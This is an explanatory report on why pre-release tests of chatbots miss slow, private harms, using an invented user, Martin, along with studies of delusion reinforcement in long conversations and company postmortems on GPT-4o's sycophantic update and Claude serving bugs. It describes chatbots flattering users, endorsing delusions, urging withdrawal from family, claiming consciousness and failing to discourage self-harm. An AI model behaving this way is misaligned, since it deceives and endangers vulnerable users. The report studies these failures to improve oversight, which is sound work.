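# Harms visible mainly to users: what tests of AI systems miss, and what user reports can show

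## What is a harm visible mainly to users, and who is in a position to see it?

A harm visible mainly to users is damage from an AI system that its user or someone close to them can at least partly observe, but that the people who built and tested the system can observe only with difficulty or not at all. The idea applies mostly to conversational systems, such as general-purpose chatbots and companion apps, with which people discuss their health, families and fears. Developers now commonly test such systems before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, note that these tests are run mostly in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Once a system is deployed, meaning that the public or customers are using it, people other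 than its testers begin to gather evidence about it.

In an invented example, Martin, a warehouse supervisor who has recently separated from his wife and sleeps badly, talks to a chatbot every night for three months. In the first week he asks about insomnia. In the third he mentions that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the canteen, and the chatbot replies that this sounds hurtful and that his unease makes sense. Later he asks for help keeping a dated record of such moments, and the chatbot gives him a template. In the tenth week his sister tells him he is imagining things, and the chatbot suggests that he is entitled to some distance from people who dismiss his feelings. By the end of the third month Martin wrongly believes that his colleagues are working together to get rid of him, and he has stopped answering his sister's calls. Yet anyone who read only one of the chatbot's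 replies would probably find it kind, perhaps even useful.

Martin has no injury to show anyone, so calling this a harm requires a definition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction with an AI assistant as disempowering to the extent that it moves people towards inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions at odds with their values. Martin holds a false belief, and if he cares about his family, he is also acting against his values.

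### Four features that hide the harm

Testers don't see the harm in this case because it happens in private, builds up over time, depends on facts about the user, and has effects that appear later or outside the conversation.

Martin types to a chatbot alone in his bedroom, on an account that nobody else opens, so no bystander would see it if the chat harmed him. By contrast, when a delivery robot knocks someone over in the street, passers-by see it and may film it.

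No single evening changes Martin's mind. In each reply, the model agrees with him slightly more than the facts justify. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. Sharma and colleagues rate single conversations on a scale where ordinary sycophancy or failing to correct a small error is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. Most of Martin's evenings would rate as mild or lower. But small distortions can compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief changes his situation, which then reflects the distortion. Martin cuts off his sister, the one person who was contradicting him, and the next night's conversation starts from that changed situation.

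Whether the replies harm Martin depends on his separation, his sleeplessness, and a spell of paranoia in his twenties that he has never mentioned in the chat. If a woman whose colleagues really were bullying her got the same replies, the advice to keep a dated record would be sound. Someone reading the text could not tell the two people apart. Rao and colleagues list the lack of insight into who uses a system as a gap in current monitoring. A participant in one of their workshops said that the stakes depend on whether the users are, for example, children, doctors or people in elder care.

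The effects also appear outside the chat, where someone monitoring it can't see them. The unanswered calls are on Martin's phone. If he resigns in the fifth month, two months after he last opened the app, the chat will contain no record of it.

These features come in degrees, and many AI harms have none of them. Tests are good at finding faults such as a chatbot giving a dangerous drug dose in answer to a plain question, because a tester can type the same question and will quite likely get the same answer.

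### Who can see what

A vantage point is a position from which someone can observe a harm. The six relevant to Martin's case are those of the tester, the developer with logs, the user, the relative or friend, the clinician, and the journalist or court.

The tester runs controlled evaluations, which are tests under conditions she sets. Each may be a benchmark (a fixed list of prompts with a scoring rule), a red-team exercise (people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour) or a simulated conversation in which a script or a second model plays the user. Unlike anyone else in this story, she can put the same question to the system a hundred times, change one word, swap one version of the model for another and read every answer. She can also write a character like Martin and simulate ninety evenings of talk. But she cannot watch a belief take hold in a real person, or see that person's sister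 stop phoning. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour that bears on users' well-being, measures behaviour that may precede harm. It does not claim that a single bad reply hurts anyone, and it states that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

The developer of a deployed system may hold conversation logs, the stored text of exchanges between users and the system. These include all of Martin's evening conversations and everyone else's, so the developer can compare the number of harms with the total number of users and conversations, which outsiders rarely can. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but privacy restrictions limited them to analysing single transcripts. A user who opened a new chat every night for ninety nights would have looked to them like ninety unrelated conversations. They also often could not observe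 what users valued or did afterwards, so they mostly rated a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs or actions, and treated this separately from distortion that had actually occurred. A user may come back and write that he regrets taking the advice, but he may also act on it and never return to say so, or never notice that anything went wrong. The absence of complaints in a log is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred.

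The problem is worse when one company trains the model and another runs the app, because the company that trained the model may have no logs at all. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that developers do not know what people do with their models unless the company deploying them monitors their use and passes the information on.

Martin sees more of the case than anyone. He was there on all ninety evenings, and he knows what he left out and what he did the next morning. He can put this into a user report, an account of a problem or harm that someone affected by a system gives to a developer, regulator, charity or researcher. But he doesn't know how the chatbot answers other people, and Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system. This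 kind of harm is also particularly hard for him to recognise, because it has distorted his judgement of the people around him, and he would need that judgement to see the problem. In the twelfth week he might well tell a researcher that the chatbot is the only one who understands him. User reports therefore need as much scrutiny as tests, and neither should be preferred by default.

His sister knew him before he changed and can say when the change began. She has not read the conversations and may not know that they exist, so her report would be second-hand. The survey in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has a form for second-hand accounts that suits what a witness like her can know. Parents, siblings, partners and others describe how the person's behaviour or emotions changed after the person started using the AI, and whether the person withdrew from real-world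 relationships. They can answer "I don't know" to the question about withdrawal. A sister could also wrongly blame the chatbot because it is new, when the separation did the damage.

A clinician sees Martin only if he seeks help or someone brings him. She can take a history, learn of the earlier paranoia, judge how firmly he holds the belief and compare him with other patients. She usually has to rely on what he tells or shows her about the chatbot's role. Her patients are also a poor sample of chatbot users, since people who are doing well have no reason to see her. Clinicians' observations can still inform testing. The requirements in *EUDAIMONIA* draw partly on two listening sessions in which more than 30 practising and academic psychologists described failures they had observed in chatbots already in use.

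Journalists and courts tend to get involved last, after something serious has happened, but they can combine evidence that the other witnesses hold separately. A reporter may interview the sister and read chats that the family hands over, and a court may be able to order a company to produce its logs and hear experts from both sides. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes the existing real-world evidence on chatbot harm as largely qualitative, legal or journalistic. That evidence suggests that harm may build up over weeks or months, though the paper does not treat the known cases as proof of how it happens. Martin's story involves no death or lawsuit, so journalists and courts would probably never see it.

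### Occurrence, frequency and cause

People who disagree about a case like this may disagree about whether the harm happened, how often such harm happens, or whether the system caused it. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

Occurrence is the easiest to establish, because one well-documented case is enough. Martin's logs, his sister's account and a clinician's notes would together show that he came to hold a false belief and cut off his family. To get onto a public record, the case must also count as an incident, roughly an event that someone records as a harm to which an AI system contributed. Definitions differ, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes two. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts events in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm or infringed human rights. The AI Incident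 Database, a public collection, counts alleged harms and near harms that implicate an AI system. An allegation from Martin's sister might be enough for the database, but the OECD's wording seems to require someone to establish cause first. Both definitions also refer to an event, which is hard to place on any one of ninety evenings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that the definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and laws add definitions of their own.

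Frequency is harder to establish, because a count of cases means little unless it is divided by the number of users or conversations to give a rate. The choice between the two matters, since Martin counts as one user but ninety conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose fixing such choices in advance with a template: among a stated group with a stated exposure, how many harms of a stated kind occur in a stated period? They also warn that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report harm, how widely people use the system, and how often harm occurs per use.

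Some made-up numbers show the trouble. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot in a year, that one in 100,000 of them comes to harm as Martin did, and that 40 per cent of these cases lead to a report. The developer then receives

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.4 = 40 reports.

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot rise from 40 one year to 80 the next. The chatbot may have become twice as harmful, it may have twice as many users, or a newspaper story may have raised the share of cases that get reported from 40 to 80 per cent. Nobody could tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

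User reports are subject to selection bias, because the people who report harm differ systematically from the harmed people who don't. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond. If only unhappy users respond, a system looks worse than it is. Martin likes the chatbot and has no complaint to make, which biases the figures in the other direction. Dai and colleagues note that other people don't report because it is too much trouble or because they don't know they can. Mengesha and colleagues find that databases built on news coverage over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. Tests have a similar problem, because people choose the prompts and the score leaves out any prompt nobody thought of.

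Cause is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Martin if he had never opened the app. He was lonely and sleepless and had been paranoid before, so he might have turned against his colleagues anyway. Growing suspicion could even have been what kept him up talking to the chatbot. The log shows what the chatbot wrote and the order of events, but not what he would have believed without it. A tester can hold conditions constant and find that one version of a model agrees with a simulated Martin more than another does. That is strong evidence of how the model behaves, but weak evidence of how its behaviour affects a person. Large numbers of public complaints do not establish cause on their own either. Dai and colleagues accept that social media posts hold useful information about how people use chatbots, but rule out strong claims about cause or absolute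 prevalence from such posts, especially without data on actual usage. Better evidence would come from following people over months who differ in their use of the chatbot and in little else. Such studies are slow, and researchers cannot simply assign people to suffer a harm in order to study it.

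## Why can an AI system pass its tests and still harm its users?

A chatbot passes its safety tests when scorers judge its replies to the testers' chosen inputs acceptable. The company behind Martin's chatbot could have run thousands of such tests, reported every result honestly, and still released a system that harmed him. His conversations were longer than the tests, and the scorers knew nothing about him. His app may have stored memories of earlier chats that no tester's copy had. Cases like his may also be too rare to turn up in a few thousand tests. Testers can fix some of these problems with money and patience, and several groups have started doing so.

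### Replies that look harmless one at a time

Most safety tests score one reply at a time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests cannot fully capture "interaction harms", which are gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships caused by repeated use. Its example resembles Martin's case. A student talks to an AI companion every day for several months, and it shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence, although each reply would pass a standard safety test. One of the paper's five authors worked at OpenAI, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

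Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current tests are static, citing reviews which found that most testers score single replies to prompts written by researchers. They add that longer test conversations are often red-teaming, in which testers play a user with bad intentions, and Martin had none. Testers also tend to write for one universal user, they argue, although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond to those differences. They cite evidence that language models are more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English.

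An AI system can also pass a test and still harm its users if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. When a chatbot writes something illegal or abusive, the harm is in the text, so a scorer can find it by reading the reply. Interaction harms are effects on the user, so a scorer can count the manipulative phrases in a reply without learning whether they changed anyone's mind.

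This argument is conceptual, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran no experiment to support it. Other researchers have since tested part of it by sending models the same message after conversations of different lengths. This works because a model composes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. If a researcher pastes in an old conversation, the model continues as though it had written the chatbot's replies.

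To produce such a conversation for *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher first spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The model, GPT-5 Instant, went along with him. By the end it had taken the name Anima and said it was becoming conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

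The team then sent test messages to five other models. Each model received 12 messages three times: with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. It received four more messages only with the full history, bringing the total to 200 replies across the five models. In one message Lee wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to hide his beliefs from his clinician. Raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on protective ones, such as pointing Lee towards help.

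GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, did much worse with the longer history. Its average risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its protective score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Without any history, it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after the full history it called itself "an emergent mind". The risk score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.90 to 2.08. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase was just short of statistically significant.

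The other two models instead became more protective. GPT-5.2 Instant's protective score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 over the first 50 turns, and in some replies it quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as a reason for concern. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 with the full history. Short tests would therefore have made some models look safer than they were in long conversations and others less safe. The risk scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differed by only 0.44 with no history, but by 1.46 after 50 turns.

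These results come from one conversation with one invented man, and the researchers collected only one reply for almost every combination. None of the five models had written the conversation history, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude, for example, would have let the conversation get that far. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the small number of models and the loosely controlled script. That study gave fifteen models the same scripted 30-message conversation, in which a simulated user moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. A fixed script makes the models easier to compare, but the user can't react to their replies.

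*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. The transcripts came from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. They contained 391,562 messages, and nearly nine in ten of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, in some cases, had tried to discourage harm. They replayed these excerpts to the newer models and collected a new reply after each user message. Another model, GPT-5.1, then checked every reply for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and claiming a unique connection with the user.

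Twenty messages is still short, so the team also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation included. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of its replies, and in 41.1 per cent when the team added 350 earlier messages.

One explanation would be imitation, since models tend to continue the patterns in their context and a history full of bad replies makes another more likely. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of length by controlling for how often the behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively helping someone to do harm.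 The automated judge agreed with human labels only 77.9 per cent of the time in earlier checks, so the individual percentages are rough. The comparison between lengths is more reliable, provided that the judge does not make more mistakes in long conversations.

The results from the two groups seem to conflict. Conversation history made GPT-5.2 safer with Lee but made GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, less safe with real users' words. Lee's story may be easier to recognise as an emergency, since by turn 50 it resembles the published case reports that inspired it, while real conversations are less focused. The difference could also come from the models or the scoring. Whatever the cause, a developer who has seen a model respond safely in one long conversation can't assume that it will do so in others.

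### A judge who does not know the user

A chatbot asked how to get in shape for a big event might suggest a moderate calorie deficit, regular exercise and a loss of one or two pounds a week. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old girl who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *Safe for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, opens with this example and measures how much a safety score depends on knowing which of the two is asking.

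In one study, researchers wrote questions about health and money, modelled on posts to the discussion site Reddit, and put them to three AI models. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice created profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several compounding risks, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once assuming a generic user and once using one of the profiles. The use of an AI judge affects how far the scores can be trusted.

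| Model and topic | No user profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

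The answers were identical in every column. The score dropped by about two points for highly vulnerable users, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", while the judge without a profile was slightly too strict for users with few problems. Averaging the scores hides this difference. A developer who looked only at the left-hand column would conclude that all three models give safe advice, which may be true for most people.

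Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and they warn against reading much into the exact figures. The judge model may also mark down almost any advice after reading that the person is poor, ill and isolated, including advice that a good doctor would give. The size of the effect could easily be wrong, but its direction is believable and held for all three models in both subjects.

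The team also tested whether the chatbot's answers would be safer if users told it about themselves. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them when seeking advice, and ten professionals ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safety. The team then added one, three or five of these facts to the questions and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, which left a gap of about one point between the informed judge and the uninformed one.

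Users seemed to choose the right facts. On average, 4.5 of the five health facts they were most likely to mention were also in the professionals' top five. For finance, the average was 3.75. So either five facts are too few, or the models made poor use of the facts they had, and the experiment does not show which. It probably also overstates how much users disclose, because it recorded what people said they would disclose, not what they actually typed. Martin, for example, would be unlikely to have ranked his old spell of paranoia near the top.

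The advice is unsafe for the girl who follows it, whoever is to blame. A developer might reasonably defend the chatbot by saying that it cannot allow for things nobody tells it, but that leaves open whether it should have asked her a question first.

### The tested system and the one on the phone

Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for programmers, and begin with an empty conversation. Users open an app instead, and the company that runs it may add standing instructions, called a system prompt, and carry details from earlier chats into new ones. The company can also change the model, and Nicholls and colleagues note that providers sometimes release small updates without telling the public. They used the original 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the more flattering update that OpenAI released in 2025 and withdrew after criticism.

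The first ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some recent models can take in more than a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and several products also keep personal details between conversations. If Martin's app does this, the reply he gets on the ninetieth evening may draw on things he wrote on the first. A tester who opens a new account and types Martin's ninetieth message would be testing the system without any of that history.

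It is hard to say how much difference memory makes, because Moore and colleagues tested no memory systems and Kempermann and colleagues say they did not address memory. Some indirect evidence comes from Moore and colleagues' rerun of GPT-4o on their stretches of real conversation. The model showed delusional behaviours in 50.3 per cent of replies, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original transcripts. For romantic or friendly attachment, the figures were 36.0 and 67.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that the original chats may have involved system prompts, memory or model versions that their replay lacked, in which case the test understates the danger.

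Much of the gap, though, arose because the team had chosen stretches where the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o had also written only about 64 per cent of those original replies. The result is consistent with apps behaving differently from bare models, but it can't show how large the difference is.

*The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), in which researchers summarise their own experiments, reports that a model's stated beliefs can drift as context builds up, even when nobody retrains it or tries to trick it. An app that feeds old conversations into new ones could carry that drift over. Models can also personalise their responses without stored memory. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research in which models inferred things about users that nobody had told them, and refused dangerous requests at different rates depending on who they took the user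 to be.

A model may also behave differently when a conversation contains clues that it is a test. Moore and colleagues warn that their own test could contain such clues, because the software they used replaced real names with fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat.

### Rare harms and small samples

Even a test that copied real use perfectly could miss a harm that happens rarely. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a chatbot fails with probability p in any one test, and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells the tester nothing about the next. The chance of getting through n tests without a failure is then

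(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is high, a clean run is unlikely. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 per cent and take natural logarithms of both sides:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

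A chatbot can pass 1,000 tests and still harm many people because the public uses it far more often than testers do. Suppose, for illustration, that harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations. The chance that 1,000 tests find nothing is about 90 per cent (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). If the public holds 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the same rate produces about 1,000 cases a day. Finding nothing in 1,000 tests would not rule out even 30,000 a day. Small percentages matter at this scale. Nicholls and colleagues quote an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, though the estimate does not measure the chatbot's effect on them.

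At that rate, a tester would need to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A computer can run that many overnight, but somebody has to read the results, and testers usually give this job to another model. If that model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, a person will then have to find about three real failures among about 300 false alarms.

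The rule also depends on the tests being independent, and 30,000 rewordings of the same hundred prompts are not. Most importantly, it depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a chatbot fails only with people who have a history of paranoia. They account for 1 in 100 conversations, and it fails in 1 in 100 of theirs, so the overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester whose prompts never include such a person could run a million tests, find no failures, and report an upper limit of 3 in a million. The true rate among the public would be about 33 times that limit.

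Another tester, who wrote every prompt in the voice of someone with a history of paranoia, would expect about ten failures in 1,000 tests. Knowing who is at risk can therefore help a tester find more failures than running a thousand times as many tests would. But the tester has to suspect the risk before writing the prompts, and that suspicion often comes from a clinician or user who has already seen the harm.

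### How testers have responded

Testers know about most of these problems. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbots for mental health safety, points out that a fixed set of prompts loses its value once developers train on it, because a model can then do well on those prompts without becoming safer elsewhere. Human red-teamers avoid this by improvising, but they are expensive. Researchers have therefore begun to automate the user's side of the conversation as well as the scoring.

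Simulated conversations partly address the objection from Ibrahim and colleagues, since the model playing the user responds to whatever the tested chatbot writes, and its character need not be malicious or average. Researchers can also test remedies without putting anyone at risk. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, a simulated former teacher with messianic beliefs talks to a chatbot in its normal state and, in a second conversation, to one that must assess her beliefs before each reply. The paper uses the pair to illustrate that recognising a delusion helps a chatbot respond safely. By turn 13 the two conversations had diverged because the simulated teacher was reacting to different replies. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes it harder to compare the two versions of the chatbot exactly.

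Nicholls and colleagues had a person play Lee partly because they doubt that a language model can convincingly play someone in crisis or stay coherent over a very long exchange. Real transcripts avoid this problem, and the replay method of Moore and colleagues lets a tester send the same real messages to any number of models. Every model they tested showed fewer delusional behaviours than the original transcripts. GPT-5.4 showed them in 15.6 per cent of replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o. But newer models were not always better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than its predecessor.

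Replay also has a weakness, because each user message responds to what the original chatbot wrote. If the new model had gently changed the subject at message three, the real person might never have written message nine, but the tester presents message nine anyway. Replay therefore measures how a model replies at a given point in a conversation with another chatbot, but does not show how the model would have steered the conversation itself.

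Tests built from real traffic also miss the users and chats that researchers can't reach. The 18 people in *DelusionEval* had noticed that something was wrong and had agreed to share their chats, which would exclude Martin. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from chatbots, helped to find participants. Moore and colleagues also dropped most of the material that made no sense without earlier messages, because a judge had to be able to follow each excerpt. This may have removed some of the cases where history matters most. They ask organisations with more transcripts to apply the method. A developer could apply it to a random sample of its own logs, which would include ordinary users as well as those who had complained.

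None of this answers the objection about construct validity, because a scorer is still reading text. To answer it, researchers need to study people. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies that measure beliefs, moods and decisions before and after someone uses a chatbot. They also suggest that once an experiment has tied a pattern in the replies to a real effect on people, testers can look for that pattern cheaply in other models. Controlled studies are expensive, however, and take place in artificial conditions.

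*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026; preprint released in February as *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*) tested nine consumer chatbots with 30 simulated users. Each simulated user combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or avoiding something. These users held 810 conversations with the chatbots, and an automated judge rated the replies on 13 kinds of risk. In a separate study, clinicians annotated material so that the researchers could check these ratings.

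Most of the nine chatbots behaved in worrying ways with some users, though certain newer models did better. Risk tended to build up over a conversation rather than appear in a single terrible reply, which supports the argument against static tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues call the pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which support that seems kind at the time feeds the habit of mind behind the illness. For instance, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps asking whether the door is locked may get patient reassurance every time, and reassurance can keep the compulsion going. In slides on *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer adds that reducing one kind of risk can make another worse. A developer who trains a chatbot to improve a single score could therefore cause harm that the score doesn't measure.

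By involving clinicians, the study improves on the work of Kempermann and colleagues, who had no expert check on their judge. But it may not be fully independent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* lists Microsoft AI among the researchers' institutions, and Microsoft sells its own chatbot. The other institutions include the UK's AI Security Institute and three universities, and the unflattering results do not suggest that the researchers hid the chatbots' faults.

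The audit was better at showing that failures exist than at showing that they are absent. Spread evenly, its 810 conversations come to 90 for each chatbot and three for each pairing of a chatbot with a simulated user. If a chatbot had no failures in its 90 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 per cent. For a single pairing with no failures in three conversations, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent, which provides almost no information. Neither figure can be used as a rate for the public, because all the simulated users are vulnerable.

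The conversations were also short. The more than 90,000 ratings mentioned in the slides, divided across 810 conversations and 13 kinds of risk, work out to about nine rated turns per conversation. Lee's conversation ran to 116 turns, and Moore and colleagues found GPT-5.4 still getting worse after hundreds of messages. With a larger budget, testers could run longer conversations, add a memory system and spread the chats over ninety simulated evenings, but they would still be simulating people whose problems somebody had thought to write down. Clinicians who read the results could judge whether a reply looked dangerous for a person like Martin, but no patient took part in the conversations.

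## When have users noticed a fault before the developer's tests did?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three occasions when people complained about a fault that had passed the company's own tests. The faults were in ChatGPT in April 2025, in Anthropic's chatbot Claude in August and September 2025, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Each company chose what to disclose about its own mistakes, so the accounts warrant some caution. But they include dates, figures and details of internal decisions that outsiders could not have obtained.

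### A model that people rated highly

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health.

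The trouble began in the final stage of training, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

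Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts instead of with live users, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing them with those still using the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

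Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, had said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy either. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, a bias that Ibrahim and colleagues had criticised in 2024. OpenAI launched the model because its test results were good, despite a few testers' unease.

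The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter them and then do well in a test that counts thumbs-up. Adding more users to the test would have reduced random error but not this bias.

OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the new model and reading their feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI does not say how many people complained or how much weight it gave their complaints relative to its internal signals, so it is hard to know how much credit users deserve. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,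 a shorter statement about the withdrawal, does thank everyone who spoke up.

An average can be favourable while a minority objects strongly, which may explain why users liked the model in the test and objected to it days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand of them had disliked the flattery enough to complain, that would have been half a million people, compared with five in a hypothetical test group of 5,000.

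Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good, to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions.

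### Faults that got in people's way

The Claude faults of 2025 came from the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. A routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers set up for very long inputs. A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A fault in a compiler, software that translates programs into chip instructions, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

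The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Users started complaining early that month, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally increased the share of misrouted requests to 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. They deployed a fix on 4 September, which took another two weeks to reach every platform.

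Some made-up numbers show why the early complaints were so easy to miss. Suppose that 1 in 100 ordinary requests gets a reply bad enough to complain about, and that on the wrong server the figure is 1 in 10. With 0.8 per cent of requests going astray, the overall share of bad replies is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10% ≈ 1.07%.

Complaints would rise by about 7 per cent, which a busy week or a batch of new customers could also cause. With 16 per cent going astray, the share is

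0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 10% = 2.44%,

and complaints would more than double. Separating a small rise from chance requires statistical methods, and it also requires complaints that are about the same thing. Real ones often aren't. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum about its own programming tool, Codex, some people report that the tool hangs, one asks whether there is an outage, and others say that it used to be better.

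The Claude reports also contradicted one another. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once this had happened to someone, the system was likely to send their follow-up messages there too, so some people had persistent problems while their colleagues noticed nothing. Someone who wrote that Claude had become useless and someone who replied that it was fine could both have been right about their own experience.

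Anthropic had tested its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer would miss a mistake that Claude corrected along the way, though the delay might still annoy the user. The compiler fault was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

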